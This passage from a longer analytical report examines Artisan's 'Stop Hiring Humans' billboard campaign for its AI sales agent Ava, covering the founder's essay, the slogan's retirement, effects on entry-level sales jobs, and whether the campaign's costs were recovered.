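| Society needs a real universal income and a shorter week | Unknown | Neither early report mentions it |

The last two points may well have been in the original, since a short summary and a news story leave out a lot. The dialer is also uncertain, because Carmichael-Jack could have been writing about a product that was nearly ready.

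In May he wrote that the slogan "isn't a sentence about humans at large", and in the revised text it "was never" one. The past tense fits a retired slogan, but "never" adds the claim that the slogan had always been meant this way.

### Testing the argument

The claim about a category of work is a fair description of Ava, which does the tasks Carmichael-Jack lists: "the email blasting, the template churn, the list-building tedium". But it describes the campaign poorly, because the posters about hangovers, work-life balance and working from Ibiza made fun of workers and had nothing to do with templates. The explanation probably came after the slogan. Carmichael-Jack had told a reporter that the billboards were "mostly just for attention", as IBTimes UK noted in the same article that quoted the essay. A slogan chosen for attention can still be sincere, but in December 2024 he said he didn't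 think people should stop hiring humans, and he didn't add an exception for tedious work.

Carmichael-Jack next argues that cold outreach, as companies now organize it, "breaks people". His evidence is an unsourced claim that burnout drives BDRs out after about 14 months. Some BDRs leave quickly because their employers promote them, which is the point of an entry-level job. Even if the work is as bad as he thinks, losing it helps a BDR only if something better is available. He also complains about quotas that rise every quarter regardless of results, but managers set those quotas, and a manager who buys Ava can keep raising them.

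He is inconsistent about rejection. He lists getting "told no" among the miseries of the job, but a few paragraphs later he counts "handling rejection" on the phone among the skills that make a good seller. Both could be true, since a live conversation teaches more than an unanswered email. But a BDR who hands the email to Ava and spends the whole day on the phone will hear "no" far more often than before. If rejection is part of what burns people out, the redesigned job could be worse.

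Carmichael-Jack says phone calls should stay human because a person can build "a moment of connection with a stranger". Artisan's dialer can call three people at once, according to TitanX, a sales technology company whose newsletter covered the change of course in August. The rep talks to whoever picks up first. This is efficient, and gentler than rival dialers that call up to ten people at once, but it fits poorly with his reason for keeping calls human. TitanX opposes this kind of dialing and has a commercial interest in the argument.

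Some of his reasons for keeping calls human could also stop applying. A better voice model could fix AI's weakness on the phone, and a legislature could change the law. Only his view that AI "probably shouldn't" build that connection would still apply after both changes, and it is tentative enough that Artisan could easily revise it.

#### Entry-level jobs

Carmichael-Jack responds to the worry that automating BDR work will "hollow the pipeline" that produces senior sellers by saying that BDRs learned to sell on the phone, while the email "just taught you to grind". He has a point, though a beginner who researches companies and writes to them also learns what customers in an industry care about.

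He defends the training but says little about how many people will get it, which is the bigger problem. Suppose a company has ten BDRs who each spend 15 hours a week calling and 20 hours on email and records. Together they call for 150 hours a week. If Ava takes over the email and records and each person calls for 35 hours, five people can do all the calling the company did before. Keeping all ten busy would take 350 hours of calls a week, more than twice as many. Some companies would want that many, but others would run out of people worth calling or senior sellers to take the meetings.

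Artisan's Carmichael-Jack expects that one human BDR with Ava "will outperform most companies' entire BDR team". If he is right, most companies could match their present results with a single BDR, and most beginners would have no BDR job to start in.

#### Customers' sales teams

He answers that every customer he has watched had more people in its go-to-market team (sales, marketing and related jobs) a year after adopting Ava. He names SumUp, CookUnity, Quora and Informa as users, and says the largest customer runs Ava alongside more than 1,000 human reps.

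Artisan has published no staffing figures to support this claim, which would be weak evidence even if true. Companies that buy sales software are often growing anyway, and customers that did badly may have cancelled before the year was up. A go-to-market team is much broader than a BDR team, so a company could drop five BDRs, add seven account managers and still count as a success. The customer with 1,000 reps might have had 900 the year before, or 1,200. A useful test would count each customer's BDRs before and a year after it bought Ava, include the customers that left, and compare the change with that at similar companies that never bought Ava.

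The claim also conflicts with how Artisan first sold the product. PetaPixel reported that Artisan advertised a 96% saving in 2024, which a customer gets only by using Ava instead of hiring a person. A customer that keeps its whole team and adds Ava spends more than before and has to hope that extra sales cover the added cost.

Carmichael-Jack writes that customers should use AI to get "five times the output from the team they already have", not the same output from a fifth of the team. Both are the same gain in productivity, and Artisan gets paid whichever one a customer chooses.

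#### Universal income and a shorter week

At the end of the essay, Carmichael-Jack says he wants a universal income (a regular payment to everyone) generous enough to let people refuse "a job that breaks them". He also wants a working week of three or four days "when society is ready for it". He expects the transition to be "uneven and politically ugly", and says that companies like his have a duty to argue for policies that make it bearable.

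This is the closest Artisan has come to answering Bernie Sanders, who asked in October 2025 how displaced workers would survive. It also makes Carmichael-Jack's position similar to that of his critics. Ramesh Srinivasan, a UCLA professor who studies technology and democracy, warned in KQED's March article that automation threatens "the social contract where people are compensated for their labor". Ian Molloy, the classroom aide who dreaded the billboards, said the safety net wasn't good enough.

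But Carmichael-Jack gives no amount and doesn't say how to pay for it. Giving every American adult even $2,000 a month, which would barely cover rent in San Francisco, would cost about $6.4 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends, though taxes could recover some of it from people who don't need the money. He also names no bill that he or Artisan supports. He doesn't mention California's SB 951, a bill on layoffs caused by AI that was before the legislature both when he published the essay and when he revised it.

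The ending also seems to conflict with what comes before it. If companies that adopt AI end up with bigger teams, it isn't obvious why everyone will need an income that doesn't depend on work. He could reply that sales is an exception, or that the losses will come later, but he doesn't. He also tells companies to get five times the output from their staff, then writes that the gains from AI should become "more time for people, not more output for companies", though a company can't use the same hour for both. Artisan could set an example by giving its own staff a four-day week, but he doesn't say that it has.

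### The retirement and the "first human BDR"

In August Carmichael-Jack added a note to the top of the essay saying that Artisan had "officially retired" the slogan and was hiring its first human BDR. The new rep would make phone calls while Ava handled the lists, emails, records and scheduling, and Artisan would publish its methods as it went.

Carmichael-Jack didn't take the slogan back. He said Artisan had "outgrown" it, but that the three words "still mean what they said". The essay contains no apology, and he was still defending the words in May, so Evan Dunn is wrong to call it an "apology post" in the TitanX newsletter and to date the retraction to May.

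Dunn's main argument is better. He writes that a company has "falsified" its own statement if it tells others to stop hiring humans and then hires one for the job its software was supposed to do. One of Artisan's New York ads had read "Your next BDR isn't human", but Artisan's own next BDR would be human. Artisan can reply that Ava never made phone calls, though the ad included no exception for phone work.

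Dunn also called the retirement a sham because Artisan's billboards were still up in Manhattan, and he included a photo of one near Tenth Avenue. This is weaker evidence than he thinks, because advertisers book outdoor space for fixed periods and an old ad often stays up until someone else rents the spot. Stronger evidence would be that Artisan bought new space for the old slogan after August, but there is no sign that it did.

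"First human BDR" can also give the false impression that Artisan had no human salespeople before. Futurism noted that the company was already "hiring a lot of humans" in December 2024, and IBTimes UK reported sales vacancies that probably date from 2025. Those sales jobs may all have been for senior sellers who close deals, in which case the new claim is accurate. The change in August was therefore narrower than it sounded, because Artisan had always hired people, including salespeople, and was now hiring one for the job on its posters.

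### "Be More Human"

Artisan's next campaign used the slogan "Be More Human". Spot and Web reported it on 11 September and presented the episode as a lesson in the line between visibility and reputation.

The new slogan was polite, and a passer-by would have had trouble telling Artisan's ad from those of its rivals. Juicebox, a recruitment company that uses AI agents, was already running digital billboards that read "Hire more humans", according to Il Foglio. In July, Notion, a software company that says it has more AI agents than human employees, had put up plain posters with the words "AI Dread?" and a phone number that played recorded messages of support. Artisan had made its name as the one company willing to insult people, and its rivals had answered with kinder slogans like the one it was now adopting.

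Artisan had been moving toward this change since 2025, when its chief of staff, Tina Sang, talked about a "more human-centric" message. But "Be More Human" is still an order, and people who remembered the hangover posters might not have welcomed it from Artisan.

### A change of mind or another bid for attention

There is decent evidence of a real change at Artisan. The company built a dialer and tools for human reps, which takes far more work than a new poster. Sang had wanted to drop the slogan well before the company retired it. It would also be strange for Artisan to pay a person to sit on the phone just as a joke, particularly when that invites people like Dunn to gloat.

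On the other hand, the reversal made a very good story, and Carmichael-Jack told it like an advertisement, following "We told the world to stop hiring humans" with news of the vacancy. The vacancy promoted the dialer, which Artisan had launched less than three months before August. The promise to share the results publicly would give the company months of material. Carmichael-Jack had also said in 2024 that he didn't believe the slogan literally, so it is unclear what belief he could have given up.

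Both readings can be right if the change was mainly in the product. In 2024 Artisan sold software that wrote emails, and a slogan against hiring people suited it. By the summer of 2026 it also sold a tool useful only to customers who employ people to make calls, and it could not sell that under the words "Stop Hiring Humans". Dunn suspects that automated email was getting harder and that customers were asking for help with calls. He offers no evidence, but either would explain the timing. Artisan then announced a sensible business decision in the way most likely to get people talking, as it had done before.

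### October to December 2026

Retiring the slogan did little to calm San Francisco's feelings about AI advertising. In October two local groups put up hand-painted posters mocking it, Maxwell (2026) reported in *San Francisco Artists Fight AI Ad Blitz With Profane Guerrilla Posters* for the local news site SFist. One group, Civic Joy Fucks, is a parody punk band whose members dress as Mayor Daniel Lurie and other local figures. The other, the Upcycled Brigade, makes hand-lettered posters against corporate power. The band joked that the real AI ads were too "cryptic" and that its own would be clearer. One poster expresses the hope that the reader will die on the streets "after our AI employee replaces you".

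"AI employee" is Artisan's term for Ava, but other companies use it too, and Maxwell doesn't name a target. She describes ads urging businesses to replace workers with AI as still all over the city two months after Artisan retired the best-known one. She also recalls the satirical billboards for Replacement.AI, which SFist covered in October 2025, about two months before the Hoodline report. One thanked artists for giving their work to AI systems without pay. Half a year later, KC Green found his cartoon dog in an Artisan ad.

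It is unknown whether Artisan has found its human BDR. In early December the essay still read "We're hiring our first human BDR", which could mean that the job was open or that nobody had updated the page. One person's success at Artisan would be a poor guide to what Ava and a single rep could do for a little-known company, because a BDR at Artisan can open calls by mentioning "Stop Hiring Humans".

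## What the campaign cost and what it earned

Artisan says it spent $2 million on billboards and gained millions of dollars a year in subscriptions. If both figures are roughly right, the campaign probably paid for itself. But both come from the company, and the sales figure it has publicized most covers October and November 2024, before the national press noticed the ads.

### Why a startup wanted to stand out

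Billboard rental revenue in San Francisco grew by around 30% between 2023 and 2025, according to an NPR article carried by Michigan Public. *Tech ads on the New York subway are up 50% this year* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that technology companies bought about 40% of the city's advertising across all media in the first quarter of 2026. They had 15% on New York's subways and buses, up from about 10% a year earlier. Both sets of figures come from Outfront Media, a large seller of outdoor advertising that benefits if outdoor ads look popular.

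Much of this growth came after Artisan's first posters, so it can't fully explain them. But Carmichael-Jack was already complaining of a crowded market in 2024. Skokleska's *Dystopian Marketing or Bold Innovation?* quotes him as saying that products like Ava were "popping up every week" and that Artisan was using its brand "as a moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. His worry was reasonable, because Artisan's product ran partly on other companies' language models. A competitor could license the same models and copy a feature within months, but it would have more trouble becoming as well known in San Francisco.

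An ordinary billboard might have helped a little. Marc Lore, who runs the food company Wonder, said the point of subway ads is to make a company's name look familiar when people who saw them later get a letter or see an online ad, not to bring direct returns. A billboard should help sales emails in the same way.

### From a photograph to a sales call

The method starts with a few ads where people can stop and photograph them. In December 2024 Carmichael-Jack told SFGATE that Artisan didn't have that many billboards up, but he wouldn't give a number. According to Il Foglio, the public ignored "Stop Hiring Humans" at first, even on a billboard beside Highway 101 near the airport. Artisan then bought space on fifty bus shelters in the city center and added the jibes about working hours. Shelters suit the method better than a highway does because people waiting for a bus have time to take a picture,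 which drivers can't safely do.

The second step is to get the photographs online, which matters more to Carmichael-Jack than reaching people on the street. Even someone who posts a picture to condemn the ad shows Artisan's name to their followers, at no cost to Artisan.

Artisan also posted the pictures itself, on about 20 Reddit forums. One, from its sponsored stand at a TechCrunch event, was captioned "Hired humans telling you to stop hiring humans". Startups Magazine's *Clickbait “stop hiring humans” marketing campaign made Artisan go viral* reports that the post got 35,000 upvotes before moderators learned that Artisan was behind it and took it down. In a company blog post quoted by OOH Today, Carmichael-Jack wrote that amplifying the controversy "turned critics into unwitting marketing allies". "Unwitting" is accurate, since people are less likely to share an angry post if they know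 the advertiser wrote it.

Journalists can then write about a busy thread and quote its comments. Their articles reach managers who never look at Reddit, and links from news sites help Artisan rank higher in search results. Finally, a few of those managers look up the company and book a demonstration.

Artisan needs very few of the people who see the campaign to become customers. *Artisan Revenue, Valuation & Funding (2025)*, a page on GetLatka, a site that collects startups' financial data, puts Artisan's average contract at $20,000 a year. Suppose the campaign reaches 100 million people, one in 10,000 of them visits Artisan's website, and one visitor in 100 becomes a customer. Artisan would then gain 100 customers and $2 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), even if the campaign angered everyone else.

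This works much better for a company that sells to businesses than for one that sells to the public. Friend, a startup that makes an AI pendant, had 11,000 ads on New York's transit system in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and people covered many of them in graffiti. Capelouto puts the cost at more than $1 million. Friend sells to individuals, so everyone who defaced a poster was a possible customer. Most of the people who hated Artisan's posters were not potential buyers of sales software, though the London campaign showed that a few were.

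### The published figures

The figures below come from Artisan, except those from the site GetLatka, which GetLatka attributes to TechCrunch. An impression is one display of an ad or post, whether or not anyone reads it.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 spent | Manhattan | New York Post interview, spring 2025, relayed by The Post Millennial |
| $2 million spent | Billboards in San Francisco and New York | Carmichael-Jack's essay, 2026 |
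| Over $2 million in new ARR | October and November 2024 | Startups Magazine and BusinessCloud |
| "Millions in ARR" | The whole campaign | Carmichael-Jack's essay, 2026 |
| $5 million in revenue | The whole company, April 2025 | GetLatka |
| $9 million+ and $9.5 million in ARR | The whole company, spring 2026 | Artisan's job advertisement |
| Tens of millions of impressions | San Francisco, late 2024 | Skokleska |
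| Over a billion impressions | San Francisco | Startups Magazine and BusinessCloud |
| Hundreds of millions of impressions | New York | IBTimes UK, May 2026 |
| "Billions of impressions" | The whole campaign | Carmichael-Jack's essay, 2026 |

The two spending figures are compatible. Digital billboards in Times Square sell in short slots, so $50,000 could have bought a brief ad there and ads at some bus stops. The $2 million covers two cities and well over a year, including any later New York ads. It doesn't appear to include London, and nobody has published a cost for the plane.

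Artisan reported $2 million in new annual revenue for the last months of 2024, before it advertised in New York. IBTimes put that figure next to the $50,000 cost of the New York ads and described the revenue as new "since the ad went live", which wrongly implied that those ads had earned 40 times their cost.

The impression counts could describe a total that grew from tens of millions in 2024 to billions in 2026. But IBTimes UK gives tens of millions for the campaign and hundreds of millions for New York alone in the same paragraph, so it must have mixed an old number with a newer one. Artisan hasn't explained how it counted. Even if it got two billion impressions for $2 million, that is less of a bargain than it looks. Each impression cost a tenth of a cent, but if only one in 1,000 reached somebody who might buy sales software, Artisan paid $1 for each useful one. Targeted ads on a site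 like LinkedIn commonly cost a few cents per impression.

Two other numbers are too vague to use. Carmichael-Jack said that 70% of the new people he met in San Francisco knew of Artisan, up from about 5%, but the people a startup founder meets aren't a representative sample of the city. Startups Magazine reports that searches for the brand rose 197% but gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from 100 searches to 297.

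The claim of $2 million in new ARR is plausible. A case study by beehiiv, a newsletter company that sold Artisan advertising, reports that its ads produced 176 sales meetings, four deals and $68,000 in ARR. That is one deal for every 44 meetings, with an average of $17,000 per deal. At those rates, Artisan would have needed about 118 deals and 5,200 meetings to add $2 million, or roughly 120 meetings every working day for two months. Carmichael-Jack reported thousands of meetings. The notes for his interview on A Product Market Fit Show, a podcast for startup founders, mention that his salespeople "do 20 demo calls per day". If that means 20 each, six salespeople could have handled 120 meetings a day.

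Artisan's total revenue is also consistent with $2 million in two months. GetLatka estimates that revenue was $1 million in June 2024, and it grew to $5 million by April 2025. The site isn't fully reliable, since it values Artisan at $15 million, less than the company raised in its Series A alone.

### Whether the ads caused the sales

In 2024, The Hustle's *An AI company is trying 'dystopian' marketing* pointed out that more awareness and leads didn't necessarily mean that more companies were "hiring" Ava. If the ARR figure is right, more companies did hire Ava, but the figure doesn't show that they did so because of the ads.

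The ads may have helped sales in November, but they could have had little effect for most of October. SFGATE called the campaign "monthlong" in December, which would mean that it started in November. IBTimes UK dates the start to October, which leaves more time, but according to Il Foglio the first posters got no reaction. TechCrunch's big San Francisco conference that year, where the viral Reddit picture was probably taken, began on 28 October.

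Artisan was also growing fast for other reasons. It had gone through Y Combinator that winter and was advertising in newsletters, and the podcast interview has separate segments on getting leads from Reddit, blogs and search engines, and LinkedIn. Carmichael-Jack called October and November the "biggest months ever", but record months are common for a startup that grows fivefold in ten months.

Artisan's later growth also counts against a simple link between attention and sales. Its ARR rose by about $4 million in the ten months to April 2025, or $400,000 a month. It then added another $4 million to $4.5 million over about a year, or around $350,000 a month. This second period included the New York and London campaigns, Bernie Sanders's post and, by the company's count, far more impressions. Cancellations may hide some of the new sales, and percentage growth usually slows as a company gets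 bigger. Still, the monthly gains should have risen if outrage had been driving sales.

The campaign's return would have been hard to measure even for a careful company. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, 2015) examined 25 large online advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of people. In the typical experiment, the range of uncertainty around the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often couldn't tell a big profit from a loss. Those experiments had control groups. Artisan could have compared enquiries from San Francisco with those from Seattle, but pictures of the campaign spread to Seattle too. The cheapest way to get useful evidence would be to ask each new customer where they first heard of Artisan and publish the answers.

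### How long the spending would take to pay back

Two million dollars of ARR is revenue that customers pay over a year. Artisan's gross profit is the smaller amount left after it pays the direct costs of language models, contact data and support. Customers who cancel stop paying.

The cases below assume that all the spending and new sales happen on the first day, and that customers can cancel only at the end of each year. Artisan has not published its margins or cancellation rate, so those numbers are guesses.

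| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| New ARR that the ads caused | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Gross profit per dollar of revenue | 80 cents | 70 cents | 60 cents |
| Revenue lost to cancellations each year | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gross profit in the first year | $1.6 million | $1.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Gross profit in the second year | $1.28 million | $0.84 million | $0.24 million |
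| Time to recover the spending | Under 4 months | About 21 months | Never |

The favorable case includes only the late 2024 ads, which are assumed to have cost a quarter of the $2 million, and attributes every sale in the two record months to them. In the unfavorable case, half of the customers from those months would have bought Ava anyway, and Artisan never recovers more than about $1 million.

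The middle case is probably too harsh, because it compares all $2 million of spending with only two months of sales. If the whole campaign generated $4 million of ARR, a figure consistent with "millions", gross profit would cover the spending in about nine months at the same margin and cancellation rate. At those rates, each dollar of new ARR eventually yields $1.75 of gross profit, so the campaign needed to generate about $1.14 million of new ARR to break even, or 57 customers at $20,000 each. Nearly two years of notoriety could plausibly have brought in that many.

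None of this includes the pay of the salespeople who closed the deals, which could easily add several months. Artisan also reportedly cut its prices tenfold in 2026, so it could lose revenue even from customers who stay. It needs almost seven customers on a $250-a-month plan to match the revenue from one $20,000 contract.

### Research on bad publicity and outrage

The best-known evidence that bad publicity can help comes from books. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (2010), by Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen, examined the weekly sales of 244 hardcover novels reviewed in The New York Times. A bad review reduced sales by about 15% for books by established authors but increased them by 45% for books by little-known authors. The paper's experiments suggested that little-known authors benefited because, although a bad review put people off an unknown book at first, the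 criticism later faded while the book still seemed familiar.

Artisan was unknown in 2024, and few companies need sales software in any given week, so most buyers would have had time to forget why they knew the name. People were also angry about the ad rather than about how well Ava worked. But a $20,000 contract, unlike a novel, may need several people's approval, and any of them can search for "Artisan" and read about the controversy again.

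The study also suggests that the tactic works less well for established authors. By April 2026 Artisan was closer to being one, at least in San Francisco, so the plane was riskier than the first posters.

Research on outrage helps explain how the pictures spread but is of little use for judging sales. In a 2017 paper on 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, William Brady and colleagues found that each additional word with both moral and emotional content was associated with about 20% more retweets. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn retested the model behind that finding in 2021. It predicted sharing no better than a deliberately silly model that counted the letters X, Y and Z, so the 20% figure deserves little trust.

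Smitha Milli and colleagues produced firmer evidence in 2025 by comparing what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed 806 users with what they would have seen in chronological order. Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in chronological order, and users didn't prefer the algorithm's selection. An angry post about a billboard could well get the same boost. But Reddit ranks posts differently, and seeing such a post doesn't mean a sales director will sign a contract.

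Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied purchases of Goya foods after the company's chief executive praised President Trump in 2020, which set off a boycott and a campaign to buy more. Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase was gone within three weeks. Shoppers can buy a can of beans just once to make a point. Companies don't buy sales software for that reason, but one that signs an annual contract during a burst of publicity keeps paying after the publicity ends, so a short burst could be worth more to Artisan than it was to Goya.

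Writing on rage bait in advertising is still mostly commentary, and no published experiment seems to have tested it for business software. A consumer case from 2025 suggests that impressions and sales can be only loosely connected. American Eagle, a clothing chain, ran an ad about the actor Sydney Sweeney's "great jeans", which critics heard as a remark about her genes. The company didn't admit to provoking anyone on purpose. It counted around 40 billion impressions, or about five for every person on Earth. Comparable sales at its American Eagle brand rose by about 1% the next quarter, though they might have fallen without the ad.

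### What the revenue leaves out

Threats reached Artisan through its website, by email and on social media, including Carmichael-Jack's personal accounts, according to Skokleska. Customer enquiries presumably came through some of the same channels, so staff looking for new business had to read the threats too. Il Foglio reports that Carmichael-Jack was in Miami when the anger peaked and decided to stay there, saying that people in San Francisco would kill him, though he may have been half joking. The small team lost time to fear and distraction, and none of Artisan's figures include that loss.

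The evidence that the campaign hurt Artisan's access to larger companies is weaker. Gazetteer SF concluded that the publicity had not gained Artisan "much access in the tech world", but it based this mainly on the team's trouble delivering promotional cakes to big firms. Big firms screen all visitors, and Artisan names SumUp and Informa among its customers. The buyer's own staff are a more likely obstacle. A sales director who signs with the "Stop Hiring Humans" company has to explain that choice to their BDRs, and may find it easier to buy from a rival. Nobody outside those companies can know how many deals Artisan lost this way.

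Dislike of the brand may also last. Karen Anne Wallach, a marketing professor at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, told NPR that "you tend to remember that kind of negative branding" in the long term. This was her opinion, based on related research, about cryptic tech billboards that make outsiders feel excluded, and she wasn't discussing Artisan. Her view seems to conflict with the book study, in which people forgot the criticism and remembered the title. But a novel's title is easy to separate from a bad review, whereas most people know Artisan only through its slogan and would remember the insult along with the company.

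The campaign angered some people who will never deal with Artisan, including the advertising students who were about to look for jobs, and gave them nothing in return. In 2025, a San Francisco resident named Allie told a KQED call-in show that the city's billboards made her feel "really pessimistic about the city". She was talking about tech billboards in general, only a few of which were Artisan's.

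Artisan evidently still thought the trade-off worthwhile in the spring of 2026, a year and a half after the first threats, when it advertised for a marketer who could turn it into "a cult brand".
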